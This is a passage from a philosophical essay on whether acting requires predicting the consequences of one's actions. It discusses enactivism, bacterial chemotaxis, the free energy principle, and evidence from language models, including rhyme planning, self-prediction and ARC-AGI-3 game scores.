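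This last step gives evidence that the predictions guide behaviour, which the theorems could not. The abandoned routes also matter, because a network that represents a push and then abandons it has represented something that won't happen. The evidence for this part is less rigorous, since it consists of Bush and colleagues' reading of particular games. The probes also recover only the network's predictions along the paths it is evaluating, not a general account of what any push would do. Still, the network predicts where the boxes will go and those predictions help select its moves, so it has a limited consequence model on the definition used here.

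Some model-free learners therefore belong with the planners in Friston's sharp distinction, even if a Q-learner with a small table does not. "Model-free" means that engineers did not build a model into the system, but a large enough network can learn to predict the results of its moves because doing so helps it win.

Sokoban is also a hard case for Brooks. The player can see the whole board at every move, but it can only push boxes, not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A robot that takes a wrong turn around a chair can back up, whereas a Sokoban player that relied on looking would discover its mistake only after the puzzle had become unsolvable.

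## Agency without a model in enactivism and autopoiesis

Enactivists would sooner call a bacterium an agent than the Sokoban network, because what the bacterium does keeps it in existence. It dies if it doesn't find food, whereas the network can lose every game and still exist. They favor the bacterium even though it probably doesn't predict where its actions will lead, as the network does. Enactivists developed this view in stages, starting from a theory of what makes a cell alive.

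### Autopoiesis

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis in Santiago, Chile, in the early 1970s. *Autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-making", was their name for the organisation of a living cell. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. These components must continuously regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings.

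In a cell, for example, enzymes build the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart, so the reactions that build it can continue. A car factory isn't autopoietic because it makes cars, not itself. A salt crystal isn't either, because although it forms on its own and keeps its shape for years, it doesn't keep remaking the processes that formed it.

At first Maturana and Varela denied that any of this gave a cell a purpose. They thought purposes belonged to an observer's description, much as critics of active inference say of the Watt governor's beliefs.

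### From self-production to purpose

Varela later changed his mind about whether living things have purposes. He and Andreas Weber started from Kant, who thought that nobody could explain even a blade of grass without thinking of it as purposive. Kant never finally decided whether the purpose was in the grass or only in our way of understanding it, but Weber and Varela held that it was in the organism itself.

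They relied on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who had started from metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping the same matter, an organism lasts only by constantly working to replace its matter. It therefore exists because of what it does, and it can cease to exist if it fails to do it.

Weber and Varela derive two kinds of purpose from this. An organism's basic purpose is to maintain its own identity. As a result, things around it become good or bad for it, which enactivists call *sense-making*. Sucrose, for instance, is food for bacteria only because they swim towards it and use it to stay alive, although the molecule's chemistry limits what they can do with it.

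Weber and Varela don't give enough support for the step from "this system maintains itself" to "this system has the purpose of maintaining itself". A candle flame also lasts only by consuming new matter, and it melts the wax that feeds it, yet few people would say that it burns in order to continue. A flame isn't autopoietic, because it doesn't build a boundary or a network of components, but it is hard to see why building them should add a purpose. Weber and Varela also argue that we know purpose from our own desires and efforts, and can recognise it in other living things because we are alive too. Our experience is good evidence about creatures that feel effort, but it doesn't show that a bacterium is one of them. (Whether an organism's concern for itself has to be felt is discussed in a later section.) Barrett complains that "value" becomes highly ambiguous in Weber and Varela's paper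 just as purpose becomes central, and that later enactivists have not cleared this up.

### Adaptivity

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, tried to fill a different gap, which is that self-production alone doesn't make any condition better or worse for a cell that is still alive. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't, so one about to run out of food satisfies the definition of autopoiesis as fully as one in rich broth. On that definition, sugar cannot be good for the cell until lacking it would be fatal.

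Di Paolo's remedy was *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can detect whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of what it can survive, and it can reverse a movement towards them. Suppose a cell has 3 units of internal sugar, loses half a unit a minute, and dies if its sugar falls below 1 unit. Without adaptivity, it would carry on unchanged and die after four minutes. An adaptive cell would respond to the fall before its sugar reached that limit, perhaps by swimming somewhere else.

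The cell can respond to falling sugar without a consequence model, because it doesn't need to estimate what would happen if it swam. Its response resembles forecasting because it depends on where the sugar level is heading, but the thermostat that turns the boiler off early also responds to a trend without such a model.

In *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, Stapleton and Froese (2015) use adaptivity to distinguish flocks from ant colonies. Simulated birds form realistic flocks if each of them avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity and stays near the centre. Such a flock arguably forms and moves itself. But it exists exactly as long as the birds follow these three rules, so it cannot do badly and then recover. When a colony of social insects runs low on food or becomes too hot, the insects change their behaviour in ways that keep the colony within survivable limits.

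### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde built these ideas into a definition that requires an agent to meet three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

**Individuality** means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody uses them together. If an agent's boundary also depended on an observer, that observer would be an agent whose own boundary needed explaining, and so on. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this regress by requiring a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and helps sustain at least one other. The network must also be *precarious*, meaning that any process cut off from the rest would tend to run down. They call such a network autonomous. A living cell is the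 standard example, but the definition doesn't require the processes to be chemical.

**Interactional asymmetry** means that the system is the source of what it does. The system need not supply most of the energy, since a gliding bird steers while the wind carries it. Measuring whether changes in the system statistically precede changes in its surroundings also fails as a test, because it can't distinguish someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls off it. Apart from a split second at the top, the two descents are physically almost the same.

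Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask only that the agent sometimes alter the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. In slightly simplified form, they write

rate of change of S = F(S, E)

rate of change of E = G(S, E)

change in p = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment. The first two equations treat them alike. F and G also depend on a set of background conditions, and p stands for those that the agent can alter. The third equation, which holds only at certain times, makes the relation asymmetrical. For the diver, p includes whether she is standing on rock. When she pushes off with her legs, she, not the environment, changes this condition, and the physics of falling applies instead of the physics of standing.

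**Normativity** means that the system regulates its interactions according to norms that come from the system itself. An organism can fail to meet these norms, for example by failing to feed itself, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. Parkinson's tremors don't meet the normativity condition because they aren't directed at anything, even though they come from the person's own body.

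Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to several cases, and only the last one in this table satisfies all three.

| Case | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | Follows its own norm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | no | no | no |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes |
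| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes |

A surgical patient is in the same position as the kitten. The standard for a successful operation comes from the patient's own body, but the doctor does the operating. This would be true even if the patient were awake, wanted the operation and could predict the effect of every cut. A defender of the requirement can accommodate the case, because the patient's predictions don't guide the scalpel. But the enactive account also explains whose good the operation serves, which the requirement isn't meant to do.

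### How a bacterium climbs a sugar gradient

Movement towards or away from a chemical is called *chemotaxis*. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several long filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a nearly straight "run" lasting about a second. When some of them turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second before setting off in a new, largely random direction.

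The cell cannot steer towards sugar, but it can make its runs towards it last longer. When more of the receptors on its surface have bound molecules from the water, an enzyme inside the cell becomes less active and produces less of the signal that makes the motors turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles less often. A slower process attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which gradually brings the enzyme back to its usual activity even if the sugar remains high. The number of tags is therefore a rough record of how much sugar there was over the last few seconds, and the enzyme in effect responds to the difference between that record and the present level.

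A small difference in run length is enough to move a cell towards food. Suppose a cell swims 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds when the sugar is increasing and 1 second when it is not. If it heads straight up and straight down the gradient equally often, it gains 30 micrometres on each run up and loses 20 on each run down. Each pair of runs brings it 10 micrometres closer to the food, about five times its own length, without the cell choosing a direction.

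The bacterium clearly meets two of the conditions. It builds its own membrane, receptors and motors, and it changes how it moves through the water by reversing those motors. It also appears to meet the condition of normativity, since it needs sugar and gets it by swimming.

However, *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot digest, because most of its receptors respond to a molecule's shape and not to whether the molecule feeds the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying chemotaxis that depends on metabolism. They say that a subsystem acts on the organism as an external constraint if it follows a fixed norm whatever the state of the whole organism. By that standard, a bacterium that swam the same way whether it was starving or full would be more like the person with tremors than it looks. *E. coli* isn't entirely like this, because it has at least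 one receptor that responds to changes in its own energy supply.

Barandiaran and Moreno add that adaptivity needs a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the rest of the metabolism. This makes sense because a cell that reacted only once its metabolism was failing would often react too late. The sensing mechanism must therefore be independent enough to give early warning but still dependent enough for its activity to belong to the whole cell, and it isn't obvious how much of either is enough.

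### Whether the chemical memory is a consequence model

The methyl tags are a good candidate for a representation. They stand for the recent level of sugar, lag behind when it changes suddenly, and affect behaviour. Mutants that cannot attach them still swim but climb gradients very poorly.

A consequence model, however, would have to link a possible action to an outcome, and the tags record only how much sugar there has been. If someone sticks a bacterium to a glass slide by one of its filaments and adds sugar to the water, its motor turns anticlockwise for longer, just as it would if the cell were swimming towards food, although the cell stays in place. The mechanism cannot distinguish an increase caused by the cell's own swimming from one caused by someone adding sugar. Barandiaran and colleagues make a related point when they say that *E. coli* has no access to its own displacement in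 space; the cell detects only an intensity that goes up and down.

The cell doesn't compare where a run and a tumble would lead, though one could argue that the mechanism as a whole contains an implicit model. The mechanism works because a direction that has been getting better usually keeps getting better, whereas a tumble leads somewhere unpredictable. But if an experimenter made every tumble bring sugar, an individual cell couldn't learn this and tumble more. The assumption about where runs lead is the observer's, as is the governor's "belief" about its valve.

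The bacterium therefore has a short memory that guides what it does, but no model of consequences. If its swimming is still an action, the constitutive reading of the requirement is false.

### The case against premises 2 and 3

According to premise 2 of the main argument, behaving for an end means doing something because of what it would bring about. Enactivists can reply that the bacterium's end is to go on being the system it already is, not some future event. Swimming brings in sugar, which fuels the reactions that rebuild the receptors and motors the cell swims with. On this view, swimming is purposive because it helps keep that system going. The cell doesn't need a forecast to represent an outcome that doesn't exist yet, because the system whose norms the swimming serves exists throughout.

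An enactivist could also accept premise 2 and reject premise 3, which says that acting on this ground requires a representation. The cell can swim now partly because its earlier swimming fed it. In that sense it swims because of what swimming brings about, although it doesn't represent the connection. Teleologists such as Millikan argue similarly, but their account depends on a history of past successes. If a perfect copy of *E. coli* formed by chance in a pond, it would have no ancestors, so on the teleologist's account its motors would have no function yet. For an enactivist, it would already need sugar and could fail to get it.

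Much of what keeps a person alive isn't action. A heartbeat sustains every other process in the body, and coughing keeps the airway clear, so both would be purposive if a role in self-maintenance were enough to make behaviour so. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring an agent to act as a whole, not just through a local mechanism operating by itself. But chemotaxis in *E. coli* also runs on a local mechanism, made up of a few kinds of receptor and a handful of other proteins. If its ties to metabolism make swimming the cell's own action, then coughing may be the person's own action too, since illness can alter the reflex and the person can partly suppress it. Burge faced the same problem when he required primitive agency to come from an organism's "central" capacities.

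The enactive objection weakens premise 3 because it describes how behaviour can serve an organism's own needs without a forecast. It doesn't yet show that serving those needs is the same as acting for their sake. Someone who doubts that a paramecium acts can therefore accept all the biology without changing their mind, although the objection gives people who already think it acts a good explanation of why it does.

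### Sensorimotor autonomy

People also do many things that have no bearing on survival. Enactivists account for this by loosening the tie to metabolism. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive approach*, caution that this makes the label "autopoietic enactivism" misleading, since the main ideas now extend the original theory and perhaps depart from it.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, use the term *sensorimotor autonomy* for patterns of perceiving and moving that sustain themselves, roughly as a cell does. Riding a bicycle is a plausible example. Balancing, steering and looking ahead depend on one another, and riding renews the skill, which fades without practice. The pattern also has its own standard of success, so a wobble is a failure of riding even on a soft lawn where a fall would do no harm.

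This gives enactivists their own defence of habits, which fail the belief and desire criteria. On the enactive view, a rat that keeps pressing for devalued pellets may still be following a norm, because the habit lasts only as long as the rat exercises it. The account also handles fairly well the case of the driver and the passenger who both stamp when the lorry in front slows down. Only the driver satisfies interactional asymmetry, because only her foot changes how the car moves in relation to the lorry. The account handles the case less well if somebody has cut the brake cable, because the driver's foot then doesn't slow the car either, but she has still done something that the passenger has not.

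A smoker's habit raises the further problem of whose norms these are. Each cigarette strengthens the habit and damages the smoker's body. Barandiaran and colleagues allow several autonomous organisations to overlap in the same material, so a cigarette might be a success by one set of the smoker's norms and a failure by another. If every self-sustaining habit counted as an agent, one person would contain many agents. It seems better to treat a person's habits as a single network and ask whether a movement serves the whole network. On this view, a man who absent-mindedly drives to the office on a Saturday acts badly because the drive doesn't serve the network, even though it fits one of his habits.

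### Hunger strikes and mistaken expectations

A hunger striker deliberately refuses the food her metabolism needs. If survival set all the norms, her refusal would be a malfunction, like a bacterium swimming away from sugar. Enactivists can answer that people also have to sustain psychological and cultural forms of life, which have their own norms. On this view, eating would betray a political commitment that is part of who she is.

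That reply makes room for her action but doesn't explain it very well. She may never have gone on hunger strike before, so she may have no habit to preserve. She would eat if the government released the prisoners she is striking for, and she might well call off the strike if she learned that nobody outside the prison had heard of it. These are signs that her strike depends on a belief about its effects. The reply may also fit anything she does. If she gave in and ate, one could say that she was sustaining her identity as a mother whose children need her. Unless someone can specify the identity before seeing what she does, it explains very little.

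Mistakes are a harder test for enactivism. Two neighbours run out of milk on a public holiday. One thinks the corner shop is open, walks there and finds it shut, while the other thinks it is closed and stays at home. They have the same needs and live on the same street, so survival norms cannot explain why only one of them went. The obvious explanation is that only one expected the shop to be open.

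Under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, an agent's change to its relation with the environment "contributes to the maintenance" of some of its processes, but the wasted walk contributes nothing. Read strictly, the definition would mean that no failure counts as an action, although the normativity condition was supposed to make failure possible. They presumably mean that changes of that kind generally help, but this brings in a record of past successes, and with it much of the teleologist's theory.

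An enactivist could say that the neighbours have different histories. Perhaps one of them goes out of habit, having bought milk there on every holiday for years. This explanation works less well if she moved in last week and is going only because someone told her yesterday that the shop would be open. She has no practised pattern to follow, and what she heard matters because it implies that going will get her milk. The rats that pressed less once they had tasted the spoiled sucrose again present the same problem in a simpler animal.

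Enactivists' best reply is to concede that these agents have models of consequences. Enactivists deny that all action needs such a model, and they can treat prediction as something that some organisms have come to use to maintain themselves. The hunger striker and the neighbours then count against the idea that norms of self-maintenance explain everything an agent does, but not against the idea that a bacterium acts without a model.

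### Robots that need nothing

Ordinary robots fail the three conditions. As Stapleton and Froese put it, an observer decides where such a robot begins and ends, and its designers decide what counts as success. The robot's existence as an agent doesn't depend on what it does.

A robot that goes to its charger when its battery runs low doesn't have precarious parts in the required sense. It seems to be an exception because it detects a dangerous trend and reverses it, and stops working if it fails. But although the robot needs a charged battery to move, its parts last without one. Someone can leave it in a cupboard with a flat battery, recharge it a year later and find it much as it was, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down into its chemicals.

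This doesn't rule out artificial agents. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Kiverstein and colleagues report that engineers have found it difficult to build machines that physically produce themselves, and describe an alternative that Di Paolo first proposed, in which a robot's patterns of sensing and moving come to sustain one another. Its norms would then come from its habits and not from a metabolism. The proposal depends on sensorimotor autonomy being as good a source of norms as life is. Someone who found the bacterium convincing because it can die may not feel the same about a robot whose worst prospect is to lose a habit. (Language models, which a later section takes up, are further from the enactive ideal because they have neither.)

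### The quarrel with the free energy principle

Like enactivism, active inference starts from systems that stay distinct from their surroundings, and several theorists have tried to combine the two. The combination would give enactivists equations for adaptivity, but they might also have to accept models of action consequences if an adaptive organism turned out to be one that minimises expected free energy.

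Many enactivists reject combining autopoiesis with the free energy principle, whose proponents have sometimes equated a system's persistence, or its Markov blanket, with autopoiesis. Persistence is not sufficient for autopoiesis, because a salt crystal persists without producing itself. A Markov blanket depends on which states carry information about which others, whereas an autonomous network depends on which processes keep which others going. A living cell can be autonomous even when its membrane does not act as a Markov blanket. For example, radiation can damage the cell's DNA without first acting on the membrane, and the cell may repair the damage and continue to produce itself.

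The deeper objection is to the standard form of the principle, which assumes that a system settles into a steady state. In a steady state, the system keeps moving among its possible states, but the probability of finding it in each of them no longer changes. According to Kiverstein and colleagues, Di Paolo and other critics reply that living things keep passing into new regimes, as in embryonic development, metamorphosis and the learning of skills. A caterpillar, for example, has no wings, so the states of flight aren't available to it until it becomes a butterfly. Adaptivity raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because an agent that alters the conditions of its own interactions, as the diver does, changes the equations that were supposed to yield the steady state.

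Looking at a longer period seems to preserve the steady state for routines. If the diver goes to the same cliff every morning, her standing and falling belong to one regular pattern, and the probabilities over a whole year may hardly change. This is much less convincing for someone who learns to drive at forty and then moves to another country, because nothing in her earlier pattern determined how often she would do either.

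Miguel Aguilera and colleagues argued on mathematical grounds that the assumptions behind the free energy principle hold only for systems that interact symmetrically with their environment. If so, the principle excludes the asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent.

Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too early to declare the two frameworks incompatible, although their co-author Tom Froese had co-written a paper that raised the historical objection. They accept that the free energy principle by itself covers far too much, including swinging pendulums and Watt governors. They call what these systems do "mere" active inference, and reserve *adaptive* active inference for systems that select actions by minimising expected free energy. Their example is a simulation by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues in which an artificial bacterium learned to perform chemotaxis this way.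 They reply to the historical objection that adaptive systems will tend to be *metastable*, drawn towards one pattern of activity after another without settling into any, and that such systems can learn in ways that depend on their past. They reply to the mathematical objection by suggesting that a principle this general may still represent asymmetric agents approximately.

Metastability answers the complaint that a system in a steady state forgets its history, but it doesn't obviously address the caterpillar example, since moving among existing patterns is different from acquiring new ones. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models they have in mind. If the principle holds only approximately, it is still unclear how good the approximation would be for the systems that enactivists care about most.

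The simulated bacterium climbs a sugar gradient by planning, but a real *E. coli* does so by comparing the current sugar concentration with the concentration a few seconds earlier. Even if the two followed identical paths, this would not show that the cell makes the predictions the simulation does.

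## Whether language models predict the consequences of their outputs

*E. coli* swims toward higher concentrations of sugar without predicting where its swimming will take it. A language model does little except predict text. Some of its predictions may concern the effects of its own outputs, depending on how its developers trained it and what they connected it to.

### From text predictor to agent

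A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. In *pretraining*, developers run it on an enormous quantity of existing text and keep adjusting its parameters so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. They do this by reducing

loss = −ln P(next token | earlier tokens)

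A language model's training loss on a word is the negative natural log of the probability it gave that word, which is the same quantity as surprise in active inference. If the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.25 after "She filled the kettle to make some", and the next word is "tea", the loss is 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69.

During pretraining, a language model predicts the next token in text that has already been written. Its predictions never affect the text it receives next, so the loss can't reward it for predicting such an effect. Its outputs affect its later inputs only when someone uses it to generate text. A program then picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the result.

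To turn a text predictor into a chat model, developers usually add reinforcement learning. The model writes whole replies, people or another model score them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring replies more probable. Suppose a user asks about the weather in Newcastle without saying whether she means the city in England or the one in Australia. In half its replies the model guesses, and these score 0.4 on average. In the other half it asks which she means, and these average 0.8. The overall average is 0.6, so training makes asking more probable and guessing less probable, each in proportion to its 0.2 difference from that average.

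Training now rewards language models for the consequences of their outputs. But the update works much like the one that strengthens lever-pressing in a model-free controller, which learns to repeat rewarded actions without predicting their results. A language model could therefore learn to ask a question without representing what asking will achieve. It could also learn to represent this because doing so increased its reward, as a network trained to play Sokoban seems to have done.

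The third kind of system is the language-model agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt how they act. It describes an agentic language model as a model plus a *harness*, the code that builds the model's prompts, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. If the model writes a command to rename a file, the harness runs the command and adds the computer's response to the model's next prompt.

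| System | What its outputs affect | Whether the effects return as input | Whether training rewarded outputs for their effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained text predictor | Nothing in training; in use, the text it is continuing | Only its own words, in use | No |
| Chat model tuned by reinforcement learning | The rest of the reply, and the user | The reply so far, and later the user's answer | Yes, through the reply's score |
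| Language-model agent | Files, websites and other programs | Yes, often within seconds | Yes, if developers trained it on tasks with tools |

A harness can also run a model that was never trained to use tools. The model would then receive information about the effects of its outputs, although no training had rewarded it for anticipating them.

### The argument that generative AI is passive

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr, Clark, Friston and colleagues (2024) accept that brains and generative AI both have generative models, but argue that these models serve different purposes. An organism uses its model to control the exchanges with the world that keep it alive, so the model must capture what the organism would sense if it took different actions. The organism can then test the model by acting on the world. Generative AI learns passively, so its models do not have to capture or control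 the sensory consequences of action. Pezzulo and his co-authors think that genuine understanding depends on testing a model through action.

A model that has learned only to continue hospital records can predict those records well and still be wrong about what a treatment would do. If doctors reserve a powerful antibiotic for their sickest patients, the patients who receive it will die more often than those who don't. The model will therefore make a death more probable after the words "started on the powerful antibiotic", even if the drug helps patients survive. Someone could learn the drug's actual effect by intervening and giving it to patients chosen at random.

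Passive learning doesn't always lead to this mistake, though. A learner driver who has read the manual can know what the clutch does before she touches it. Pretraining text likewise describes actions and their results, in medical textbooks, recipes, and records of computer commands with their output. A network that predicts this text well may encode how actions affect many outcomes, including the effects of the kinds of commands that the network itself could produce.

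Pretraining does not train a network to choose outputs based on their consequences. Given a story about an incompetent bomb-disposal trainee, a good text predictor will have him cut the wrong wire, even if it encodes what cutting that wire does. If agency requires both knowing the consequences of actions and using that knowledge to choose among them, a model that has only been pretrained more clearly fails the second part.

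### A loose loop between action and perception

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, had already replied to an earlier version of the passivity argument. They think language models fit active inference, except that the feedback from action to perception is weak. On this view, every token is a tiny action. A model's outputs affect the world when people publish them, carry out plans in them, feed them into other software or pick up ideas from them. Some of the resulting text reaches the training data of later models. But developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and most effects of a model's outputs never reached its successor.

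Kulveit and colleagues also point out that a language model receives its own outputs in the same form as its other input. They compare this to delusions of control, in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. The comparison fits because a separate program picks each token, and the network receives that choice only when the token is fed back as input. In this respect, a language model is like the strange particles of active inference, whose actions affect their internal states only through the senses.

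Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to tighten. Developers might train a new model on web pages that an earlier one had helped to write, fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or update it continuously during those conversations. Each method would return the effects of a model's outputs sooner than the one before. They predicted that a tighter loop would improve models' awareness of themselves, and illustrated this with a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. Knowing her hair colour would help her find herself on the screens, but waving a hand would work much better.

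They also predicted that a model in a closed loop would learn to change the world to match its predictions. This is doubtful if the only training is pretraining. Suppose a model often calls a certain bridge "iconic" and travel writers copy the word, making travel writing easier for the model's successor to predict. Pretraining fits the successor's parameters to the new articles, but it doesn't strengthen whatever made the earlier model's word spread, because the loss depends on how well a network predicts the text, not on why the text became predictable. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, strengthens outputs according to their consequences.

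### How far tools and training have closed the loop

Developers have since closed a much shorter loop than the three that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2023. An agent that runs a command can read the result almost at once, and reinforcement learning on such tasks makes successful sequences of commands more likely. Kulveit and colleagues counted web search and training environments as only a minimal version of a closed loop, because a model's actions after release still did not affect its training. Nor do the actions of any agent whose parameters stay fixed while it works. Such an agent retains what it learns about a particular computer only while that information remains in its notes or in the text it can read.

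The requirement can be met without permanent learning, however. The bather who corrected herself at the hotel tap would have had a consequence model for it even if she had forgotten it by the next morning. Tools let a language model intervene and see what happens within a task, so for this requirement they largely answer the complaint that it cannot.

A model that acts over many steps can lose the reasoning behind its earlier actions. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol performed on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar computer games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. The model could still read a list of its recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning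 and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

An agent can learn from a failed prediction only if it still has the prediction when the result arrives. The official harness returned the results but discarded much of the reasoning that might have contained the predictions. OpenAI benefits from showing that its model is better than its score, but the comparison used the same model and the same games, so a low score can reflect poor memory in the harness. Allen's caution about animals that fail a devaluation test also applies to language models, since the tester may have failed to engage a model of consequences that the system has.

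### Facts, present states and consequences

Evidence that a language model knows what an action does in general, and represents the current situation correctly, is not evidence that it predicts the consequences of its own outputs. An agent about to empty a folder on someone's computer would have a reason to stop only if it predicted that its next command would destroy the only copy of a week's results. It could fail to predict this even if it encodes the fact that the command deletes files permanently and correctly represents which files the folder contains.

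The best-known early experiments tested whether language models represent the current state of something, such as a game board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, yet probes of its internal activity could recover which discs stood on which squares. When the researchers altered this activity to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to match the moves that were legal on that board. Richens and colleagues distinguish such results from their own subject, models that predict how a state will change.

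A network trained to predict moves in Othello games comes close to having a model of action consequences. A move in Othello is legal only if it captures at least one disc, so predicting legal moves well involves working out whether each possible move would capture something. But the network was trained only to predict recorded moves, many of them from games of random legal moves, and was never rewarded for winning. Its training therefore didn't push it to make a capture more probable because it was a good move. The network could encode what a move does without choosing moves for their effects.

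### Planning a rhyme

A language model's output also affects what it can write later, because each word limits how the sentence can end. A poet who needs a rhyme therefore has to plan for it early. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic. They asked it to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", and the line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green".

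The model therefore represented a word before writing it, and this representation influenced the words that came before it. This is good evidence of a goal within the text but weaker evidence of a consequence model, because the influence may run only from the intended ending to the words that suit it, as in a creature with only ideomotor links. Stronger evidence would require an experiment showing that the model represents where a particular next word would lead and rejects the word for that reason.

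The planning also does not show that reinforcement learning was necessary. Human poets choose rhymes in advance, so a text predictor that predicted the rhyme early would be more accurate on the rest of the line.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Anyone who plans several steps ahead has to predict their own later actions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict their own replies. They asked models about their replies to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character would be. After training on this task, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had also been trained on records of the first model's behaviour. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones, such as those with long replies.

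In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer risky gambles, using examples that never stated the preference. The models then described themselves as inclined to take risks.

These experiments test whether a model can predict its own output, which is different from predicting what that output will change. A man may know that he will swear if he drops his phone, yet not have thought about who is in the room. But predicting some consequences requires self-prediction. An agent that considers moving a file now and updating the links later can foresee the outcome only if it can predict whether it will update them. The failures on longer replies suggest that the models Binder and colleagues tested, which are now old, were weak at this kind of self-prediction.

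### Foreseeing the effect of a tool call

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Web Agents with World Models*, tested whether language models can predict how an action will affect the world outside the text. Their example of the danger of not foreseeing such effects is an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable plane ticket. They gave models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a web page and an action, and asked which page would follow. The models did much worse than people. They chose better actions when told what each option would lead to, and a separate model trained to predict the changes also improved the agents' choices.

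The models of 2024 thus seem to have been better at using predictions about web pages than at making them. The bare text predictor has the opposite problem, since it may encode a consequence without using it. This finding is weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are far more capable and have had much more training with tools.

An agent that models what its actions cause should benefit from choosing its own experiments. *DiG-bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can discover the hidden rules of games, cites a study in which agents had to reverse-engineer programs, formal languages and equations. Being able to intervene helped them only in some cases. An agent gains little from an experiment if it doesn't know which result would count against its current theory.

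### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games in which players must work out for themselves what the controls do and how to win. The games share no rules that a player could learn in advance. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player takes a turn, so each change is a clue to what the last action did.

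The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human:

score for a level = (human's actions ÷ player's actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. A cap on the score prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the total. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones and count for more, so completing the first three levels of a five-level game earns at most 40 per cent. At least two people out of ten, with no special preparation, completed every game.

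When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the games reserved for testing commercial models, at 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two slightly later models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never turned the container the right way and then poured.

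Opus 4.7 had learned two immediate consequences there but could not link them into a course of action. That knowledge might be enough for immediate goals, but the goals in these games take many moves to reach.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 per cent when the harness also preserved its private reasoning and compressed long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one such run, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels.

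Astra's notes recorded where objects were, what each control did, and the order of its planned changes. In one game it wrote the equivalent of "extend the first piece to length 3, retract the second to 2, then shorten the first to 1". In a separate test where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote separate programs to find routes, handle the rules of combat, model the patrols, and compare its predictions with what then appeared on the screen.

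These programs have several features of a model that the agent possesses. They can be wrong about the patrols, and the agent can run them without making a move and correct them when they don't match what appears on the screen. The model of the game is also explicit, although much of it is stored in files and not in the neural network. Where it is stored doesn't affect whether the agent meets the requirement if the agent is the whole system of network, harness and files. Someone who thinks only the network could be an agent will count the files as equipment rather than part of the agent.

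### What a high score is evidence of

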